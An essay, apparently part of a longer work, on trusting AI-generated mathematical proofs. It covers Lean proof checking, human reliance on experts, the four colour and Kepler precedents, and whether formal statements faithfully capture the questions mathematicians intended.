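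Until recently, proof-checking software would only have replaced one barrier with another, because writing Lean code was a specialist skill. In September 2026, Computational Complexity observed that people no longer need to write it themselves, because AI can generate it. Anthropic researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions. They used Prove2Me, a platform that splits a large theorem into small tasks for people and AI agents to do in parallel (DAPLab, *Prove2Me*, 2026). Contributors don't need to vouch for one another, because Lean checks each piece.

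In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove the hypothesis that time, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them, up from the previous record of about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that the employee left every mathematical choice to the model. But the employee was hardly a typical amateur, since they had access to a model that was not available to the public. Mathematicians also read and condensed the argument, and reviewers checked it for gaps.

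Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, only partly supports this view. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), he values mathematics because it lets people demand justifications from AI that they can check themselves, which helps them stay in charge of their own decisions. But he also describes a case in which a successful check achieved very little.

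In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan began a project with the mathematician Maryna Viazovska to formalise her proof of the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined, and the team accepted AI contributions, which it revised to meet its standards. Then the company Math Inc. stopped communicating with the team and used its AI agent to finish the formal proof. Avigad calls the formalisation on its own "close to worthless", since nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for future work, and feared that nobody would tidy up the AI's long-winded code if the company declared the project done. Math Inc. has since shared the credit and promised to help improve the code.

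Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs similar work. People wrote only the theorem's one-line statement, and comparator and nanoda both confirmed the proof. But Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* acknowledges that the proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

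## The view that relying on others is normal and AI will explain its results

People relied on mathematics they could not check long before AI produced any. Those who hold the third view do not find this alarming, and they think people will rely on AI mathematics in the same way. They also expect the opaque proofs of 2026 to become readable as AI gets better at explaining. Either argument could be right without the other. For example, relying on experts could be reasonable even if nobody ever explains the Riemann archive.

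### Good reasons that someone else holds

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic defence of relying on others in the 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. Hardwig believed, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for it. Hardwig argued that if an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layperson has good reasons to think that the expert does, then the layperson has good reasons to believe it too, even if the layperson could not follow the expert's evidence.

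Hardwig argued that deferring to someone else can be more rational than thinking for oneself, even where that is possible. People who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts also rely on others. Hardwig pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone.

De Toffoli and Duede want proofs to be intelligible, but they accept that mathematicians in practice have to trust each other when they borrow tools from outside their expertise. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers mentions using the AI system Aristotle to formalise a complicated paper in Lean without needing to know any Lean.

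Computer chips show why relying on others usually works. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, an American mathematician, noticed errors in some of his calculations with prime numbers and traced them to the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip. An affected chip gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Most owners would never have noticed the fault, but they heard about it on the news, and Intel offered them new chips. Millions of people could safely go without checking their divisions because a few people did check, and because every affected chip had the same fault.

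### The four colour theorem

In 1976, mathematicians had to decide whether to rely on a computer, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove the four colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border get different colours. Alfred Kempe had published a proof in 1879 that people could read for themselves, but mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

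The 1976 proof starts from the assumption that some maps need five colours. Among those maps, one with the fewest countries cannot contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the map would not need five.

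Appel and Haken listed nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of them. A computer then ruled out each arrangement using much longer versions of the same reasoning, so no such map exists.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). For Tymoczko, a proof has to meet three criteria:

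- It is convincing, so that a rational reader accepts the conclusion.
- It is surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it.
- It is formalisable, meaning that it relies only on logical relations between concepts.

Tymoczko thought that mathematicians must be able to go through a proof, and that nobody could do this for the computer's part of the Appel–Haken proof of the four-color theorem. He saw running the program as an experiment that filled a gap in an otherwise traditional proof. He concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were changing what they meant by "proof".

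The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Students fail to follow many proofs, and nobody concludes that these are not proofs. Haken was not troubled either. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), he told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

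Mathematicians adapted to computer proofs without settling the argument about them. In 1997 four mathematicians published a simpler proof of the four-color theorem with 633 arrangements, though it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, so nobody has to trust the original programs. A project called Flyspeck finished formally verifying Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, in 2014.

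Tymoczko also asked readers to imagine a supercomputer that reports a contradiction in basic arithmetic, with a proof too complex for any mathematician to understand except in the most general terms. Would anyone believe it? When Lean's kernel accepted a proof of `False` in July 2026, everyone treated it as a bug. It helped that this proof was short enough to read.

The four colour theorem is a good precedent for relying on computers, but a weaker one for relying on the Riemann archive. Gamburd points out that people devised the strategies behind the proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture and could explain them, while the computer did the tedious part. The Riemann proof meets two of Tymoczko's criteria: it is formalisable, since it is already formal, and it convinced the Lean and Mathlib communities within a day. But nobody can survey it, and at first nobody could explain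 its strategy.

### Who has done the checking

Hardwig's argument holds only if a chain of people who rely on one another, however long, ends with someone who has the evidence. The Pentium owners relied on news reports based on tests of the chip by Nicely and others.

When a chatbot told the shop owner that the original price was 72 dollars, no one had checked that answer. At best, people had tested the model on similar questions. That can still be a good reason to rely on it, just as people rely on a thermometer that has given correct readings in the past. However, a thermometer does the same thing every time, while a chatbot may be asked a question unlike any its testers tried.

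A company can also replace the model without users noticing. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, asks how anyone would know a system was still reliable if people stopped checking it. Idrissi would accept good evidence that a system makes fewer mistakes than people on some task, but wants independent audits to continue even then. The audits would catch individual errors and keep the evidence for trusting the system up to date.

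Asking a second chatbot is only a partial substitute for human checking. Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three other models and asks them to find mistakes. This often saves time, but Idrissi does not treat the models' agreement as confirmation because their errors are not independent.

People have better grounds for relying on the Riemann proof than on most chatbot answers, because it was checked in public and anyone can repeat the check. The people who checked it can vouch that the theorem is true, but they cannot yet say whether the same method would settle a related problem, so someone who needs to know that has nobody to ask.

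Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, objects more broadly to relying on answers alone, arguing that understanding and usefulness are inseparable because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. This seems too strong for everyday arithmetic, since the shop owner can use the correct price of 75 dollars without knowing any theory of percentages. But the argument fits the sales tax mistake, where the owner asks the wrong question and gets a correct answer to it.

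Engineers have made the same kind of mistake with much worse consequences. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank while crews were lowering it in a fjord. Its designers had used standard software, but their model was too coarse around one part of the walls and underestimated some of the forces there by 47%, so they made the walls too thin. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the base failed. The engineers could safely rely on other people for the software's numerical methods, but they had to judge for themselves whether the model suited the structure.

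Hardwig's defenders are right that not knowing how a result was obtained is often harmless. But they assume that somebody will keep checking, and they give no reason to expect this.

### Asking AI to explain

The second argument is about explanation. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student's account of a symposium at Stanford in May 2026, Panidapu reports that Tao divides work on a proof into three stages: generating it, verifying it and digesting it. Generating and verifying a proof have a clear goal, to find out whether the statement is true, which makes them easier to automate than digestion, which Tao called "subjective and human-paced". When mathematicians write up their own proofs, they connect them to earlier work, describe any new tools and comment on which techniques worked. AI write-ups tend to skip this, and may give a deep inequality no more space than an obvious simplification.

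Tao asked the audience to imagine a problem that AI had solved and verified, but on which no human expert could give a talk or answer questions. Six months later, the Riemann proof came close to this. But mathematicians can still explain work done with AI. Gamburd contrasts OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof with related work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's work to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

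AI may also be able to explain the proofs it produces. Levent Doğan asks why a system that proves theorems so well should be bad at explaining them. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that when AI produces a readable and checkable proof, people can study its techniques and generalise them. He compares mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems to cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure because they value the experience of running experiments. The comparison works for proofs that people can read, but from an unreadable proof they would get the result and learn little about the mathematics behind it.

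Gowers thinks that unreadable write-ups may be only a temporary nuisance. If AI solves many open problems and formal proofs remove any doubt about the solutions, but the write-ups are hard to follow, a reader could ask a language model to explain the ideas at whatever level of detail they wanted. Gowers says models are often pretty good at this already and will presumably become much better. Even selecting and explaining the best results might not remain a human job for long, since a future model could write a textbook to suit each reader.

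There is some evidence that this is already happening. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) reports using AI to understand mathematical ideas better. But Baker is a research mathematician, and is much better able than most people to notice when an explanation is wrong.

Software may offer another precedent, because programmers have always had to make sense of code other people wrote. Letovsky's *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) describes a 1980s doctoral thesis on how to automate this, based partly on transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. Since a Lean proof is a kind of program, Letovsky hopes that some of what researchers learned about understanding programs will carry over to proofs.

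### How AI proves Euclid's theorems

A November 2026 study suggests one reason why a system might prove well but explain badly. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. For each proposition, they gave the model the statement and a list of everything it could cite, namely Euclid's definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions, but not Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

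Li and colleagues then compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid. For each pair of proofs, they divided the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two items out of four and score 0.5. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition averaged 0.68, while an Opus proof and Euclid's averaged 0.37.

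The models tended to go back to first principles. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. When the models did cite earlier propositions, they reached further back. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 for the human proofs.

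Part of the difference in citations probably arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath often leaves basic assumptions unstated. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same path as Euclid's but cited at a different level of detail, and only 27% took a different route. The share taking a different route was higher for harder propositions, rising from 10% where the human proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest.

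Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case, because the AI proof and the human one share no citations. In modern notation, the proposition states that if a:b = c:d, then (a + b):b = (c + d):d. For example, 2:3 = 4:6, so 5:3 = 10:6. Euclid supposes that the conclusion is false and derives a contradiction using three earlier propositions. The AI proof goes back to the definition of equal ratios, which is that a:b = c:d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb (larger, equal or smaller) in the same way as mc compares with nd.

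A direct proof from this definition can go as follows:

1. Choose any m and n, and compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is larger than m, subtract mb from both, which leaves ma and (n − m)b.
2. Since a:b = c:d, these compare in the same way as mc and (n − m)d.
3. Add md to both of the latter to get m(c + d) and nd. So m(a + b) compares with nb in the same way as m(c + d) compares with nd.
4. If n is not larger than m, then m(a + b) is larger than nb and m(c + d) is larger than nd, so the comparisons match again.

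This is arguably easier to follow than Euclid's argument, which also assumes without proof that a magnitude in the required proportion exists. Commentators have criticised that step for centuries. So a proof from first principles doesn't necessarily explain less, at least when it is this short. In a proof of thousands of pages, a reader who kept returning to the definitions would probably lose track of the argument.

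Li and colleagues suggest that people cite established results to save effort, whereas the models had no reason to treat any item on the list as more important than another. That would partly answer Doğan, because a good explanation has to pick out what matters, while a proof can be correct without doing so. But Li and colleagues did not test whether readers found the AI proofs harder or ask the models to explain anything. They also left out formal proofs and modern mathematics.

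### Explanations that nobody has checked

Idrissi's experience is less encouraging than Baker's. Idrissi finds AI useful for research but is much less impressed by its writing, which spends several paragraphs on elementary details and leaves the key point hidden in a turn of phrase.

Gamburd doubts this will improve by itself. In mathematics, the reward that matters most in training is the proof checker's verdict, which is the same whether or not anyone can read the proof. Gamburd therefore expects AI to produce proofs too complex for anyone to understand in a lifetime. But companies can change what they reward. Li and colleagues think training models on human proofs, or rewarding them for citing established results, might change the style of their proofs.

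Rewarding explanations is harder than rewarding proofs, because no kernel can check whether an explanation is right. If companies rely on readers' ratings instead, they reward explanations that people like, which may not be correct.

A formal proof guarantees that the theorem is true, but not that a chatbot correctly explains why. Without a formal proof, even the answer may be wrong. The chatbot's explanation to the shop owner, that adding 20% undoes a 20% cut, was clear but wrong. Idrissi warns that polished writing can make such mistakes harder to notice. In research mathematics, an AI may introduce an extra assumption or apply a theorem where it does not hold, while much of the surrounding mathematics is sensible. Experiments on persuasive wrong answers have examined how often people miss such errors.

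Readers can test an explanation by using it. For example, someone who has learned the pairing trick for sums can try it on a new list of numbers and check the total by plain addition. Only an expert can test the explanation of a research proof this way, by proving a related result or predicting where the method fails. Mathematicians did some of this work themselves for OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which they rewrote for human readers.

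Gowers is optimistic about explanations but less optimistic about the future of mathematics as a whole. He asks readers to imagine a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect more slowly, if people no longer see a reason to spend years becoming experts. Chatbots might still explain any theorem on request, but few people would be able to tell whether the explanations were right.

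## What proof-checking software leaves for people to judge

Whether society needs people who understand AI mathematics depends partly on how much a machine check settles. Anyone can rerun a kernel without understanding the proof, but the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement that comes with it. Somebody still has to judge statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement, with all its definitions, means the same as the question people asked.

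### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Klowden and Tao illustrate the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Here the natural numbers start at 1. Suppose an AI system starts them at 0 instead. Then a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and n = 3 satisfy the equation, because 1³ + 0³ = 1³. The system could give a formal proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

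This mistake is easy to make in Lean, whose natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. A blog post for mathematicians, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), discusses a version equivalent to this one:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := sorry
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement with a missing proof, but nobody can replace `sorry` with a real proof because the statement is false. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

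Statements that are weaker than intended are more dangerous than false ones, because the software accepts their proofs, while a false statement causes trouble for anyone who tries to prove it. In the worst case, the conditions contradict each other. If a theorem is about whole numbers that are both less than 3 and greater than 5, any conclusion follows, since there are no such numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a milder case from a collection of Erdős's problems. The collection's Lean version of Problem 124 was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

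### Three layers of checking

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that the phrase "the proof has been verified" mixes up three questions:

- **Valid derivation:** Does the proof follow from the axioms, step by step? A kernel checks this at almost no cost.
- **Faithful statement:** Does the formal statement mean the informal question? An expert who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to check this, and each new statement takes about as much work as the last.
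- **Significance:** Is the result new, and does it matter? Mathematicians settle this over time, and the work grows with the number of results.

They also point out that people used to check fidelity as a by-product of reading proofs. Anyone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and will probably notice anything odd in the theorem's statement. When a machine checks the proof instead, someone has to check fidelity deliberately.

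The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 raised questions about whether the formal statement matched the mathematical claim and how significant the result was. The prize problem has several versions, and OpenAI's proof covers those in which an outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without such a force. They also report that later in September, reviewers had not finished comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

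### Why a kernel cannot compare a statement with a question

The argument that software cannot settle fidelity comes from a dispute about proving computer programs correct. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem because many of them read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. Long mechanical proofs that a program works never go through this process, so they thought such proofs could not earn the same trust. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer added that a proof can only relate formal objects to one another, so it cannot show that a formal description matches something outside the formal system, such as the behaviour of a physical computer.

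Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's point to mathematics, where the thing outside the system is a question as mathematicians understand it. Their argument is a regress:

1. Suppose we want a machine to check that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q.
2. A kernel can only compare formal statements, so someone first has to translate Q into a second formal statement, S′.
3. The kernel may then accept a proof that S and S′ are equivalent. But now someone has to check that S′ means the same as Q.
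4. A third formal statement would raise the same problem, so the process ends only when someone judges directly that a formal statement matches an informal one.

Two formal translations of Fermat's Last Theorem that both allow zero would be equivalent and both wrong. If only one allowed zero, a formal proof could show that they differ, but not which one Fermat meant.

Kallel and El Louadi conclude that a human must make the final judgement and that no tool could do so even in principle. The regress shows that a kernel cannot make it. But a language model can read the informal question, so it can compare S with Q directly, as a person does. Neither its verdict nor a person's would be a proof. The argument therefore shows that fidelity cannot be guaranteed as strongly as the kernel guarantees the derivation, but it does not settle how reliably AI could judge fidelity.

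### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi also list six things that someone comparing a formal statement with its informal original should look for:

- **Quantifier order.** Phrases such as "for every" and "there is" appear in the wrong order.
- **A substitute target.** The formal statement is deliberately different but easier to work with, and people argue informally that the original follows from it.
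- **Private definitions.** The statement defines a standard notion afresh instead of using the version in a reviewed library.
- **A narrower class.** The formal statement covers fewer objects than the informal claim. For example, one of OpenAI's statements defines a property of groups by means of certain spaces, but Lean's rules about sizes of collections limit which spaces count. An expert has to decide whether this matters.
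- **Conditions met only by construction.** The proof shows that an object meets a formal condition, but people dispute whether the argument applies to the object they have in mind.
- **Home-made encodings.** A theorem about what computers can do depends on how the statement describes computers. If that description is wrong, the theorem may say little about real computation.

The fifth item may not be a separate kind of mismatch, because a kernel has confirmed that the object meets the condition as the statement defines it. If that definition is right, how the proof constructs the object doesn't matter, so any remaining doubt must be about the definitions or the kernel.

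The order of "for every" and "there is" can change a theorem's meaning. "For every person there is a day that is their birthday" is true, but "there is a day that is every person's birthday" is false. This order matters in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. For balls of radius 1, the formal theorem implies that the density inside a large sphere of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where the constant c may depend on the packing. A stronger theorem would have a single c that works for every packing.

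Hales's team chose this version knowingly, though Kallel and El Louadi present it as a departure from the intended statement that the mechanical check did not reveal. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the team write that one constant c would work for all packings, but that they formalised only the weaker statement, in which c may depend on the packing. That is enough for the conjecture, because c/r tends to zero as r grows, however large c is.

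The difference matters for finite containers, as Scharf explains in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"* (2017). If c can be arbitrarily large, the bound may be useless for a sphere of any given size, so the formal statement is faithful to the conjecture but too weak for someone packing a container. Scharf therefore calculated a single constant that works for every packing. Hales's retrospective, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), gives it as 24,373. With that constant, the bound for a sphere of radius 1,000,000 exceeds π/√18 by only about 0.024.

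### OpenAI's ten results

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with formal proofs. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs took up about 20.6 MB, while the statements, in twelve separate files, took up 55.6 KB. Someone checking whether the formal statements matched the claimed results could therefore ignore more than 99.7% of the code. Even the statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, which was still in dispute four weeks later, was only 223 lines long.

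The twelve files contained 218 definitions of their own, supporting 38 theorem statements. The file on spherical codes had 60 definitions for four theorems. Another file, on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, had 40, including its own versions of a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) and the class of problems called NP. Two of the results needed only three definitions each. A reader has to compare every such definition with its usual meaning, which takes far more expertise than the number of lines suggests.

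The project's records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI did the recorded check of the statements. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that people may still have read the statements. They also credit OpenAI with keeping the statements separate and publishing the review status at all.

Definitions in Mathlib are safer because many people have reviewed and used them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. Klowden and Tao note that someone could still, in theory, corrupt mathematics by subtly altering a key definition in the library.

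Much of modern mathematics is still missing from Mathlib. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, assessed 207 papers from a leading journal. They judged that Mathlib already had every definition needed to state the main results of 40, and that writing the missing definitions for another 30 would be a major research project.

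Xena describes a case where the missing definitions were especially long. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because a wrong definition of one of those groups would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false. But a definition that accidentally let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

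### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Its statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge and Claude did not have to supply one. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention and the statement excludes 1.

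The Lean and Mathlib communities compared the archive's final theorem with a statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so nothing in the archive could change what the statement meant. Experts then had to judge only that short statement and the library definitions behind it.

Those definitions have also passed other tests. For example, Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals π²/6 at 2, the value Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century. A wrong definition would be unlikely to pass many such tests. The Riemann hypothesis still required human judgement, but experts had done most of that work before the proof existed.

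### Faulty statements in published collections

Less famous statements get less attention. OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 included Lean code for 290 theorems. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

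Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. They wrote programs that look for common traps in Lean's arithmetic. For example, 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 both equal 0 in Lean's natural numbers. The programs raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, including duplicates from different versions. Many warnings were harmless, but 398 came with mechanical confirmation of a fault, such as a counterexample, contradictory conditions or an unjustified axiom.

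These faults can distort test scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 statements with confirmed faults, and neither could prove any of them. After corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak instead make a system look better than it is.

Careful experts make such mistakes too. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers, then reviewed each one in depth. Afterwards they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, and the team fixed them all.

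For another seven papers, the models found that the published theorem was false without an unstated assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0, so the bound is 0, although the quantity it should limit is positive. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 2, which specialists would take for granted. A literal translation of such a theorem would reproduce the false statement.

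A correct judgement can also go out of date. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that moves a number x into the interval between a lower and an upper limit. One version first takes the smaller of x and the upper limit, then the larger of that result and the lower limit. Another applies the limits in the opposite order. The two versions agree whenever the lower limit is no greater than the upper limit, but with a lower limit of 5, an upper limit of 0 and x equal to 7, the first gives 5 and the second gives 0. Replacing one version with the other changes the meaning of every theorem that mentions the function, even though the theorems' text stays the same and their proofs may still pass.

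Their software records which definitions a reviewer relied on and flags the review to be redone if one of them changes. In a test on successive versions of Mathlib, it flagged only 118 of 12,898 simulated reviews. Software can therefore save reviewers from repeating most of their work.

### Whether AI can judge fidelity

The errors that AI found in Browning and colleagues' statements are strong evidence that AI can do this work too. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, compared AI and human reviewers directly. They had Aristotle translate 60 university-level statements into Lean, and accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI models both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Three people then reviewed the same translations without seeing the models' scores.

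The AI verdict matched the human majority on 54 of the 59 usable translations. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. The human majority rejected only two of the 46 translations that the AI method accepted. An earlier test had a similar result. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), an expert rechecked 138 translations that AI judges had passed and scored only three as unfaithful, though the expert could see the AI scores.

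Human reviewers sometimes misjudge whether a Lean translation is faithful, so their verdicts are not always the right standard. One statement in Zhang and colleagues' tests was that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks right, but Mathlib uses the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has no inverse. The Lean version is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, while two AI models gave it 6 and 10. In two other cases, newer models flagged errors that most of the human reviewers had missed, and checks in Lean confirmed the errors.

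AI reviewers also reject faithful translations, and these false alarms make up a larger share of rejections as translations improve. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of unfaithful translations but also rejects 10% of faithful ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, so only 8% are right. When GPT-5.2 reviewed translations by two newer models, Zhang and colleagues attributed 4 of its 54 rejections to real translation errors. That count also came from AI reviewers, one of which was assessing some of its own translations. Someone who could not tell a real error from a false alarm would struggle to use such a reviewer.

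Two AI reviewers can also miss the same fault. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) examined problems that should have one answer but whose formal versions allowed two. Two models both judged 17 of these formal statements faithful. When the researchers pointed out the second answer, both models reversed all 17 verdicts. They may have recognised the fault once they knew where to look, or they may have given in to a leading question. A fair test would also have challenged them about correct statements.

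So checking fidelity can be partly automated, and the best AI reviewers may already check textbook statements better than a typical human expert. There is less evidence about research statements that come with dozens of new definitions. The strongest result for those statements, from Browning and colleagues, used expert authors, several AI audits and people who checked the AI's findings.

### Trusting a reviewer one cannot check

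Someone who can't read Lean would still have to trust even a reliable AI reviewer as an authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority too. By a sceptic's standard, he doesn't know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them himself. That standard is too strict for everyday use, but it gives more reason to doubt an AI reviewer than a kernel, because several independent kernels can confirm a derivation, and there is no comparable way to confirm what a statement means.

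AI reviewers can make some of their verdicts easy to check. Che and colleagues use the example n − m + m = n, for natural numbers where m is at most n. If that condition is dropped, their software finds the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1. Since 0 − 1 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Anyone who knows this convention can confirm the problem without trusting the software. But if a reviewer reports finding no problem, the user has no counterexample to check and has to rely on the reviewer's record with similar statements.

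A second translation helps somewhat. Two people or systems can formalise the same question separately, and a kernel can check a proof that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues found such proofs for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations. The other 70 remained undecided, because failing to find a proof does not show that two statements differ. Agreement makes a careless slip less likely, but both translators may have misunderstood the question in the same way.

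Sometimes the only way to find out what a theorem was meant to say is to ask its authors. Browning and colleagues did this when they could not tell from the paper. They found that papers often left conventions unstated, such as which of several definitions of a solution to an equation applied. An AI reviewer could have listed the possible readings, but the authors knew which one they had intended.

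People outside mathematics have the same kind of authority over their own questions, as the shop owner does over the sales tax. They can exercise that authority without reading Lean, but they need an accurate account, in ordinary language, of what the system has calculated or proved. They also have to read that account closely enough to notice when the system has answered a different question.

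## Whether there are enough experts to check what AI produces

If only experts can judge whether a formal statement means what it should, the number of experts limits how much AI mathematics others can safely rely on. Mathematicians had checked and rewritten one OpenAI result from 2026 by the day the company announced it. A second OpenAI result that year came with a formal proof, but people were still arguing about it weeks later.

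### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a large grid with spacing 1, most points have twelve others exactly 5 away: four along the grid lines, and eight at offsets such as 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances. Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more ways, so the number of unit-distance pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed ε above 0, he expected the number of unit-distance pairs to stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

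OpenAI's model refuted this by replacing the grid with arrangements that come from larger and larger number systems. The problem is about geometry, but checking the answer required people who knew algebraic number theory.

OpenAI announced the result on 20 May. The same day, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a simpler proof, which they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The paper has nine authors, although Kallel and El Louadi count five. Its reference list includes a web page consulted on 9 May, so the work had started before the announcement. Two OpenAI researchers had asked one of the nine, Daniel Litt, to check the model's proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he writes that he was soon convinced. Will Sawin then noticed that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many.

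Gowers, one of the nine authors, writes that he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail, so not all nine checked it fully. Another author, Victor Wang, thinks it helped that the argument is only a few pages long for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. People might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof from September has 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and Gamburd notes that soon after its release nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all.

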